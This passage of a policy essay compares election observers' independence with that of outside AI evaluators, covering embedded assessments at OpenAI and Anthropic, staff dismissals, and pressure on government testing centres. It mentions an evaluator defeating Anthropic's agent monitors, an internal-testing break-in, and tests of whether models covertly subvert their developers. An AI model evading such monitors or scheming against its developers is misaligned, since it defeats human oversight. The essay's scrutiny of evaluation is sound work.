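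### Rival missions that praise bad elections

A government can also invite observers who will contradict the critical ones. When Azerbaijan held a parliamentary election in 2020, ODIHR published a 42-page report concluding that the law and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet countries, published a ten-page report describing the election as competitive, open and free. Another friendly mission declared that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

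*Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) covers 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020 and identifies 141 observer organisations. It classes organisations as low-quality if they are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Low-quality observers were at 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality observers stayed about the same.

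Willingness is difficult to measure, so the researchers used two indirect signs: whether an organisation had signed the profession's main code of standards, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), and whether more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. High-quality missions' reports averaged 43 pages. Both signs are crude, because an honest group that observes one election may never have heard of the Declaration, and the Council of Europe's assembly counts as high-quality despite the bribery scandal. But the main results were similar with either sign.

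A country's ties to Russia predicted whether it hosted low-quality observers better than its level of democracy, which was an unreliable predictor. Other things being equal, a country that sent no exports to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting them, and one that sent a quarter of its exports there had a 60% chance. Membership of regional organisations full of autocracies also raised the chance, though less consistently. These are correlations, but Russia has openly promoted alternative missions since the early 2000s, when protests against rigged elections brought down several post-Soviet governments. A Russian organisation founded in 2002 or 2003 used the same initials as the CIS and issued nearly identical reports, so that a government could claim two endorsements.

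Russia also accuses ODIHR of double standards. *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on how governments answer criticism from observers, treats such attacks on credibility and the use of friendly missions as separate strategies. A friendly mission can help a government without convincing everyone. Bush and colleagues cite research by Kelley Morrison and others which found that, after a flawed election, protest was less likely when observers disagreed than when they all criticised the vote. Voters may also trust a less qualified mission. In Tunisia, observers from the Arab League did more to make an election seem credible than better-qualified ones from the EU and the United States.

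This practice resembles rating shopping, but a government can help create a new observer organisation, which gives it more choice than a borrower, who can usually pick only from established agencies. A powerful AI developer could do the same by funding a new institute with an impressive name.

### Who softens a verdict, and when

Even reputable observers sometimes approve bad elections. Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, uses data on 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had monitors, and documents from more than 600 missions. Regional organisations with many undemocratic members were the least neutral. Small non-governmental organisations criticised more freely but had fewer resources and less influence over the government.

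The circumstances of an election also affect observers' verdicts. Kelley (2009), in *D-Minus Elections*, found that observers' endorsements were associated with fear of violence, the wish to encourage a young democracy, and politics within their own organisations, even after allowing for the irregularities they had seen. Dodsworth, in *Double standards*, similarly found that Western observers between 2002 and 2012 were less likely to allege fraud if they feared violence or if the country was a strategic partner. They also judged African elections more leniently than others, which neither factor explained.

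Not all of these motives are corrupt. An observer who thinks the word "fraud" may start a riot faces a dilemma, and an AI evaluator might face a similar one over a finding that could cause panic. But politicians soon learn to exploit this caution. Reporting the finding in full, with careful timing and wording, would be safer.

Sometimes the pressure comes from an organisation's own side. Council on Foreign Relations' *Election Monitoring* recounts that in 2007 the International Republican Institute, an American non-profit, wanted to release its own estimate of Kenya's election result, but the US embassy disliked the figures and opposed the release. Observers can also have a stake in an election's success. The OSCE both supervised and judged Bosnia's 1996 election, so a harsh verdict would have reflected badly on its own work. An AI evaluator would have the same conflict of interest if it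 assessed safeguards it had helped a developer design.

Kelley found many cases of organisations being too lenient but none of an organisation inventing fraud. So when missions disagree, the most critical one is usually the most credible. She classed organisations as high-quality if they criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections they observed, and compared what happened at elections attended by different kinds of monitor.

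| Monitors present | Election of acceptable quality | Change of government |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 61% | 35% |
| Low-quality only | 49% | 15% |
| None | 48% | 12% |

Low-quality monitors made almost no difference. The effect of high-quality monitors is less certain than it appears in the table, because a government that plans an honest election has less reason to avoid strict observers. Randomised studies, such as the one in Moscow in 2011, avoid this problem, but they compare polling stations within an election rather than whole missions.

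### What the Declaration of Principles requires

More than 20 organisations drew up the Declaration, and 55 now endorse it, according to ACE Project, an online library on elections. Under the Declaration, an organisation should not send a mission unless the government first guarantees certain conditions.

- Access: observers may go anywhere in the country, and may examine every stage of the election and all its technology without signing a confidentiality agreement.
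- Staffing: the government does not interfere in the choice of observers or try to limit their number.
- Publication: the mission may issue its findings without interference.
- Reprisals: no authority threatens or punishes anyone, foreign or local, who works for the mission or gives it information.

Missions may ask for these guarantees in a written agreement. They should also refuse money and logistical support from the government they observe, disclose their funders on request, and exclude people with conflicts of interest. They must be open about their methods, stay long enough to judge the campaign and the aftermath as well as the vote, and publish a preliminary statement and a final report. If their presence might lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election, they should stay away or say publicly that their presence does not legitimize it.

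These rules are stricter than most AI evaluation contracts. An evaluator that followed them could not give a developer the right to make redactions or reject particular staff. The ban on confidentiality agreements would be hard to copy, though, because an AI developer has many legitimate secrets, while an election has few beyond the individual ballot.

Enforcement of the Declaration is weak. Signatories promise to explain any departure from it in their public statements and to answer questions from other signatories, but nobody can fine or expel them. Bush and colleagues note that fewer than half of the signatories attend the annual meetings on implementation, and that many fall short of the standards. Kelley complains that final reports often appear late or not at all. Governments do not sign the Declaration, so its ban on reprisals could not help Melkonyants, who went to prison for alleged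 cooperation with foreign monitors.

The main sanction is damage to reputation. A signature gives journalists and donors a quick way to tell a serious organisation from a sham, and a published standard lets critics point to a specific breach. This works only on organisations that care what these groups think, and the friendly missions mostly don't.

### Whether the safeguards work

Hyde describes how observers and cheats have adapted to one another. In the 1986 Philippine election, local monitors reported counts directly from polling stations, which helped show that President Ferdinand Marcos had lost. Such parallel counts, now usually based on a random sample of stations, make it very difficult to falsify the total without being noticed. From the early 1990s, missions also sent long-term observers months ahead to catch abuses during the campaign.

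Governments moved to methods that are harder to condemn. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* gives the example of Armenia, where observers reported widespread fraud in 2003. Before the 2007 election, the government relied on biased media coverage and pressed state employees to campaign for it, and the observers gave the election a passing grade. The article also summarises a study of 944 elections, in which good monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law. The study cannot easily show that monitoring caused the declines, but it is a warning against publishing a fixed list of tests. Publishing the method lets others check the evaluator's work, but it also lets a dishonest party see what the evaluator will miss. Evaluators could publish their general method and keep the choice of sites, dates and samples secret.

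Kenya's presidential election of 8 August 2017 exposed a different weakness when several foreign missions praised the voting within two days, before the electoral commission had finished collecting results or declared a winner. They included the Carter Center's mission, co-led by the former US secretary of state John Kerry. The commission then declared President Uhuru Kenyatta the winner, but on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the result because the process had not been transparent or verifiable enough. The commission had also failed to give the court's experts the full access to its servers that the judges had ordered. The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections?* (2018) reports that angry Kenyans told Kerry on Twitter not to come back for the next election.

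The observers had a reasonable defence. They had mostly praised the voting and the counting at polling stations, where the court found fewer problems, and had urged the losing side to take its complaints to court. But the public heard that the election was sound. Kelley had suggested in 2012 that missions agree to wait a fixed number of hours before announcing a verdict. Such a wait would discourage races for publicity, but in Kenya the decisive evidence took weeks to emerge. The missions could instead have withheld any overall judgement and listed the stages they had not checked, such as the electronic transmission of results, at the top of their statements. An AI evaluator that has tested a model but not the company's internal use of it could likewise withhold an overall judgement and state that gap at the top of its report.

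### What refusing to observe achieves

The hardest rule to follow is to stay away when the conditions are not met. A mission that refuses to go gives up whatever it could have learned there. Kelley warns that friendly observers are likely to take its place, and that missions to difficult countries are occasionally the most successful. In Panama in 1989, for example, observers helped expose an attempt to steal the election.

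Refusing to observe elections has had mixed results. The OAS declined to observe a Venezuelan election in 2004 because the invitation had arrived only two weeks beforehand. This kept its name off a rushed assessment, but the election went ahead. ODIHR refused to observe Russian elections in 2007 and 2008, yet Russia admitted its missions in 2011, 2012, 2016 and 2018, so a refusal need not end access for good. But Russia imposed a limit of 60 observers in 2021 and did not invite ODIHR to the 2024 presidential election. ODIHR's refusals protected it from endorsing elections it could not properly observe, but they did not persuade Russia to offer better terms.

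The effect of staying away also depends on what other organisations do. Parliamentary observers from the OSCE and the Council of Europe went to Russia in 2007 without ODIHR, and said the election was not fair. In Azerbaijan in 2015, ODIHR cancelled its mission because the government had limited the number of observers. The Council of Europe's assembly sent observers anyway, and they called the election a step forward, which gave the government the approval that ODIHR had tried to withhold.

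Hyde lists coordinated public refusals as one of observers' responses to such restrictions. If the serious organisations had all stayed away in 2015 and explained why, Azerbaijan could have cited only the praise of friendly missions. AI evaluators could agree in advance on the minimum access they need and publish the names of developers that refuse it. This would be difficult for small organisations that compete for the same few developers, and it would fail if one respected evaluator accepted worse terms.

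## AI companies and the evaluators they admit

AI evaluators have begun to agree on minimum terms, as election observers did, but they have little power to insist on them. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four outside organisations under agreements with different limits. By early December one of them was complaining publicly about how little it could see. Even so, these agreements give outsiders far more access than they had a few years earlier.

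### The record before 2026

Outside testers were already short of time in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates. But METR said in April 2025 that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with only simple tools. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that once took months.

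Evaluators do not need permission to test a model when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three 2025 reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, but lists METR's work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so their developers could not cut the tests short. However, the newest assessments mostly examine how a developer monitors its model internally, which evaluators cannot learn from a downloaded copy.

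Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation depend on the company's terms of service. In late 2023 Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, found that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of stills from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account after he reported this, then banned a second one he opened to continue the work. A company can describe such a ban as ordinary enforcement, because testing whether a model will produce forbidden material requires requesting it. In March 2024 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to ban or sue people for good-faith testing.

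Campaigners have faced legal pressure too. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served the papers at his home. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and Encode denied that he funded it. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. But OpenAI also demanded Calvin's communications about a California AI safety bill, which is harder to explain. These groups were not evaluators, but a small evaluator would struggle just as much with the legal costs.

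### The first embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is a good result for so little work, but it is not evidence about the monitoring systems that the employee did not test.

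In July and August, METR spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a small team could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR published a detailed report in late August.

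Both companies then promised more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". That phrase is vague, since a new recruit and a head of research have very different access. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior researchers working on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend).

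Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they give a different explanation for each dismissal.

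Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The letter calls the investigation unprecedented and says OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they then stood. Forlini reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

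Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny giving a journalist information about OpenAI's newest models.

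OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It has also denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

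Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that two of them had worked on the investigation, or that one was METR's contact. The motive and the state of the rules are in dispute. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say it was writing some of them as it went along. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the rules that applied in August, without revealing what anyone had shared.

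The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have sincerely regarded his message as a leak while he thought he was doing his job. If so, OpenAI was not punishing him for raising a safety concern.

Evaluators need contacts inside a company because they can ask only for records they know about. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. An employee can mention that a log exists or that a monitoring system was switched off during an important experiment. If Korbak broke a clear rule, his colleagues need to know what it was so they can keep talking to evaluators safely, but if he did not, they have reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

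Company whistleblowing policies may not help employees who answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise issues and confirms their right to report to government agencies. Employees have also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. But the evaluator METR is not a government agency, and an employee who answers its questions as part of the job is not obviously raising a concern. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, still called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that a frontier company had published. It noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none, though they may have done so since.

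Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. The argument holds even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The company wrote the rules, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and kept the evidence, so outsiders would find even a fair decision hard to trust.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but six weeks later the company announced a new agreement with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would give evaluators much narrower access, which is now the main complaint about the new programme.

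### What the November agreements allow

OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, involving four organisations, on 16 November. Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. If all six work full-time, that is more than 30 times the staff time of METR's pilot at Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. The other two organisations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work.

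| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
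| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

**Access.** OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs from a long list of possible resources, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

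Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This is better than Iran's right to reject nuclear inspectors for any reason or none, but OpenAI still decides whether its own objections are valid. OpenAI also controls its employees' contact with evaluators. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

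**Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of this rule. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for a weekend. Apollo does not need OpenAI to confirm this if it finds the failure in a log, but it must ask if it has no access to the log. If OpenAI declines to confirm the failure, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

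This rule has a sound purpose, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator should not publish unconfirmed claims as fact. But a request for confirmation may reveal who talked, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the problem. After the October dismissals, an engineer might well decide not to mention the monitor. Apollo would then not know to ask about it, and would have no refusal to report.

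**Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Read literally, that phrase could cover most of what an embedded evaluator sees. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

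The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and the Hugging Face break-in arose during internal testing. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the public could not learn of it from the report. The full version does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management cannot keep a finding from its overseers, though they may not act on it.

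Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is probably the most valuable clause, because readers will be able to see a refusal and ask what OpenAI was protecting. Readers of METR's earlier pilot could not do this, since companies could withdraw silently.

Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. No outside arbitrator is involved, so OpenAI, the company being assessed, has the final say. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends equipment and desks.

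### The case for starting small

Starting cautiously has some merit, because evaluators who work on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, and employees have to spend time helping them. A short pilot lets both sides find out which restrictions are necessary. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

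Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act. He also thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its White House commitments without mentioning the pledge. Both judgements seem right, because narrow access is reasonable for a pilot but isn't what Altman had promised.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said beforehand that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it chose to take part. Election observers face a similar choice when conditions are poor, between staying away and attending with a public warning.

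The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

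Chen's reply does not say what Apollo will get, and his word "initial" leaves room for more. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the scope is too narrow for the assessment that OpenAI announced. That assessment was to test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
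- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

Records from one part of one model's training might be relevant to the first claim, for that model. They could hardly settle the third, which requires evidence about what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale reached a similar view in a memo, saying that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess and less than OpenAI had announced.

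The episode is also an early test of Apollo's right to explain its limits. The right worked in that the public learned of the problem within weeks, rather than from a footnote in a final report. It has not yet been enough to change Apollo's access, and Apollo has to keep negotiating with the people at OpenAI it has embarrassed.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI's terms have attracted the most criticism, partly because its evaluators published so many of them. Its competitors face the same questions about who decides what the evaluator sees, whether the evaluator can report a refusal, and whether the company can back out unnoticed.

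Anthropic was the first to admit an embedded evaluator, and Amodei's pledge of an ongoing arrangement goes beyond a pilot with an end date. In November METR reported on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and NPR says the report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to letting AI build its successors. The publication of such an uncomfortable report is better evidence of openness than a promise. The value of Amodei's pledge will depend on clauses like those in Transluce's agreement, especially those covering refusals and results from unreleased models.

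Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot of February and March 2026 on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI. METR could read the raw reasoning of each company's most capable internal models, but it relied on what the companies chose to tell it about how they used and monitored AI internally. Someone working inside a company would be more likely to notice what the company had left out.

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments. General support does not establish which systems an evaluator may examine, and a company can withdraw it without breaking any agreement.

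The companies' written safety policies give them similar freedom. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". A developer could turn away every evaluator next year and still argue that it had followed any of these policies.

### Commercial ties and the next invitation

Goodfire has the most complicated relationship with OpenAI. It will use its own commercial platform, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a great deal to lose from a quarrel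 with a developer that might still want to buy it or use its products. Although Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, it would be a mistake to count it as an audit.

Consulting companies can have larger ties to AI developers. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude, Anthropic's model. A company that has invested that heavily in selling services based on a model has a stake in the developer's reputation, even if it refuses a fee for a safety assessment.

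The nonprofit evaluators have other kinds of ties to the companies. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing methods meant to stop models from scheming, so parts of its new assessment may concern work it helped with. People also move between the organisations. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has the same reason to be lenient as a rating analyst who hopes to join a client.

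None of this is retaliation, and there is little evidence of retaliation against AI evaluators themselves. Midjourney banned a researcher it had not invited, OpenAI's subpoenas went to campaigners, and the reason for the October dismissals is still disputed. METR reported no threats during its pilot, and Apollo's quarrel with OpenAI is about access. Evaluators may have received less visible threats that they have not disclosed, but outsiders cannot assume so.

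Dependence is much better documented, because the evaluators have described it themselves. It can arise without anyone at the company behaving badly. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and the broader assessment is due to follow early in the year, but Transluce and OpenAI have not settled its terms. Transluce may therefore be finishing its report on OpenAI while asking the company for better access.

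## Governments and the bodies that test AI

Taxpayers fund government testing centres, so these centres should find it easier than Transluce to risk a dispute with a developer. But they are more exposed to pressure from their own governments. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments. Most public information about these events comes from unnamed officials.

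### What happened to the American centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre, then called CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Two of the sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and one added that some senior White House figures had not known of his selection in advance.

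The administration's public explanation was vaguer. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term.

Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job and had obviously lost the job because of his association with the company. That is plausible, but a government could also reasonably hesitate to let a recent Anthropic employee judge the company's models. The anonymous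 accounts do not show which concern mattered more.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. The Journal linked it to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

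The order gave part of the testing to other agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described the change in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical, but he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible because its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

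The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but CAISI was silent, so the public had only Anthropic's word for it. When CAISI is silent, a developer can quote its praise and leave out its criticism, much as a bond issuer could publish only its good ratings.

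Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported this from two unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department confirmed it the same day. The department gave no reason, although an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

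On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the site's source was a White House official, who blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

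The coordination problem seems to have been real. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash in June between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a Politico report that named seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI.

In early November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre or give a reason for the arrangement. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.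 No altered finding has come to light, but the centre currently publishes no reports, so nobody can compare its conclusions with a public version.

### Redirecting a centre without breaking the law

None of these steps appears to have been illegal. Transformer explains that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, and that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have to listen to it. Its director has no fixed term, so the White House could remove Burns within a week. José Bustani's fixed term at the OPCW allowed a tribunal to rule his dismissal unlawful, though it did not keep him in office. The centre also has no legal right to publish, so officials could stop its reports with an instruction.

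The centre's small size makes it easier to redirect. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year government loan. Losing three senior people would have a noticeable effect on an office of this size.

A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A separate draft would also have the centre license IVOs. A statutory role would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself have saved Burns's job or ensured that reports were still published. To do that, the law would also need to limit the grounds for dismissing the director and require publication. The Constitution may restrict limits on dismissal.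 In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. A duty to publish might be easier to defend in court, and it would still bind the centre after a change of director.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which exists mainly to promote economic growth. That aim may conflict with reporting that a profitable model is dangerous. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State, which all have relevant expertise. A move could reduce this conflict, but a cabinet secretary could still redirect the centre.

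### The case for political control

If a centre's findings affect national security, it is reasonable for elected leaders to decide what it studies and who sees the results, because voters can remove them, unlike the centre's scientists. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals do the same. The NSA also has information about foreign hackers that it cannot share with a civilian office in the Commerce Department.

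Being closer to the White House could also make the centre more influential. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict it.

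These are good arguments for letting a government set the centre's priorities and classify dangerous details, but not for letting it change a conclusion. They also do not explain why the centre had to stop publishing altogether. Its May 2026 report on a DeepSeek model, for instance, concerned a Chinese product and served American policy. A short pause while agencies set up the new process was easier to defend, but Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November, five months into the pause, the centre still was not publishing. It could have published a summary of each test and withheld the details that would help an attacker.

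### Legal footing in Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has no stronger legal protection than the American centre. It is part of the government's science ministry, and no statute guarantees its existence or its right to publish. In February 2025, without needing a vote in Parliament, ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

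| | Can it require developers to give access? | Who can redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | The commerce secretary and the White House |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models offered in the EU | The European Commission, within limits set by the AI Act |

The British institute nevertheless appears to have been more effective. According to Transformer, it has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, CAISI. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports AI safety work, but anyone can check the companies' documents.

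The British institute is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it gained an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Closeness to the government therefore need not weaken a testing body, at least while ministers want it to succeed. But ministers also want investment from the companies it tests. In July 2025 the institute's parent ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI that included exploring investment in British data centres. This conflict of interest is similar to the World Bank's over China's ranking, but there is no evidence that it has affected any of the institute's tests.

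The EU AI Office has much more legal power over developers. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses. An administration that wanted to end this role would have to change the law, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

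The law protects the Office less well from the Commission. The Office has no separate legal identity, and its head is a Commission official. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Commission could therefore delay an investigation to avoid a trade dispute, and it would not have to repeal any law to do so.

### Pressure on testing bodies elsewhere

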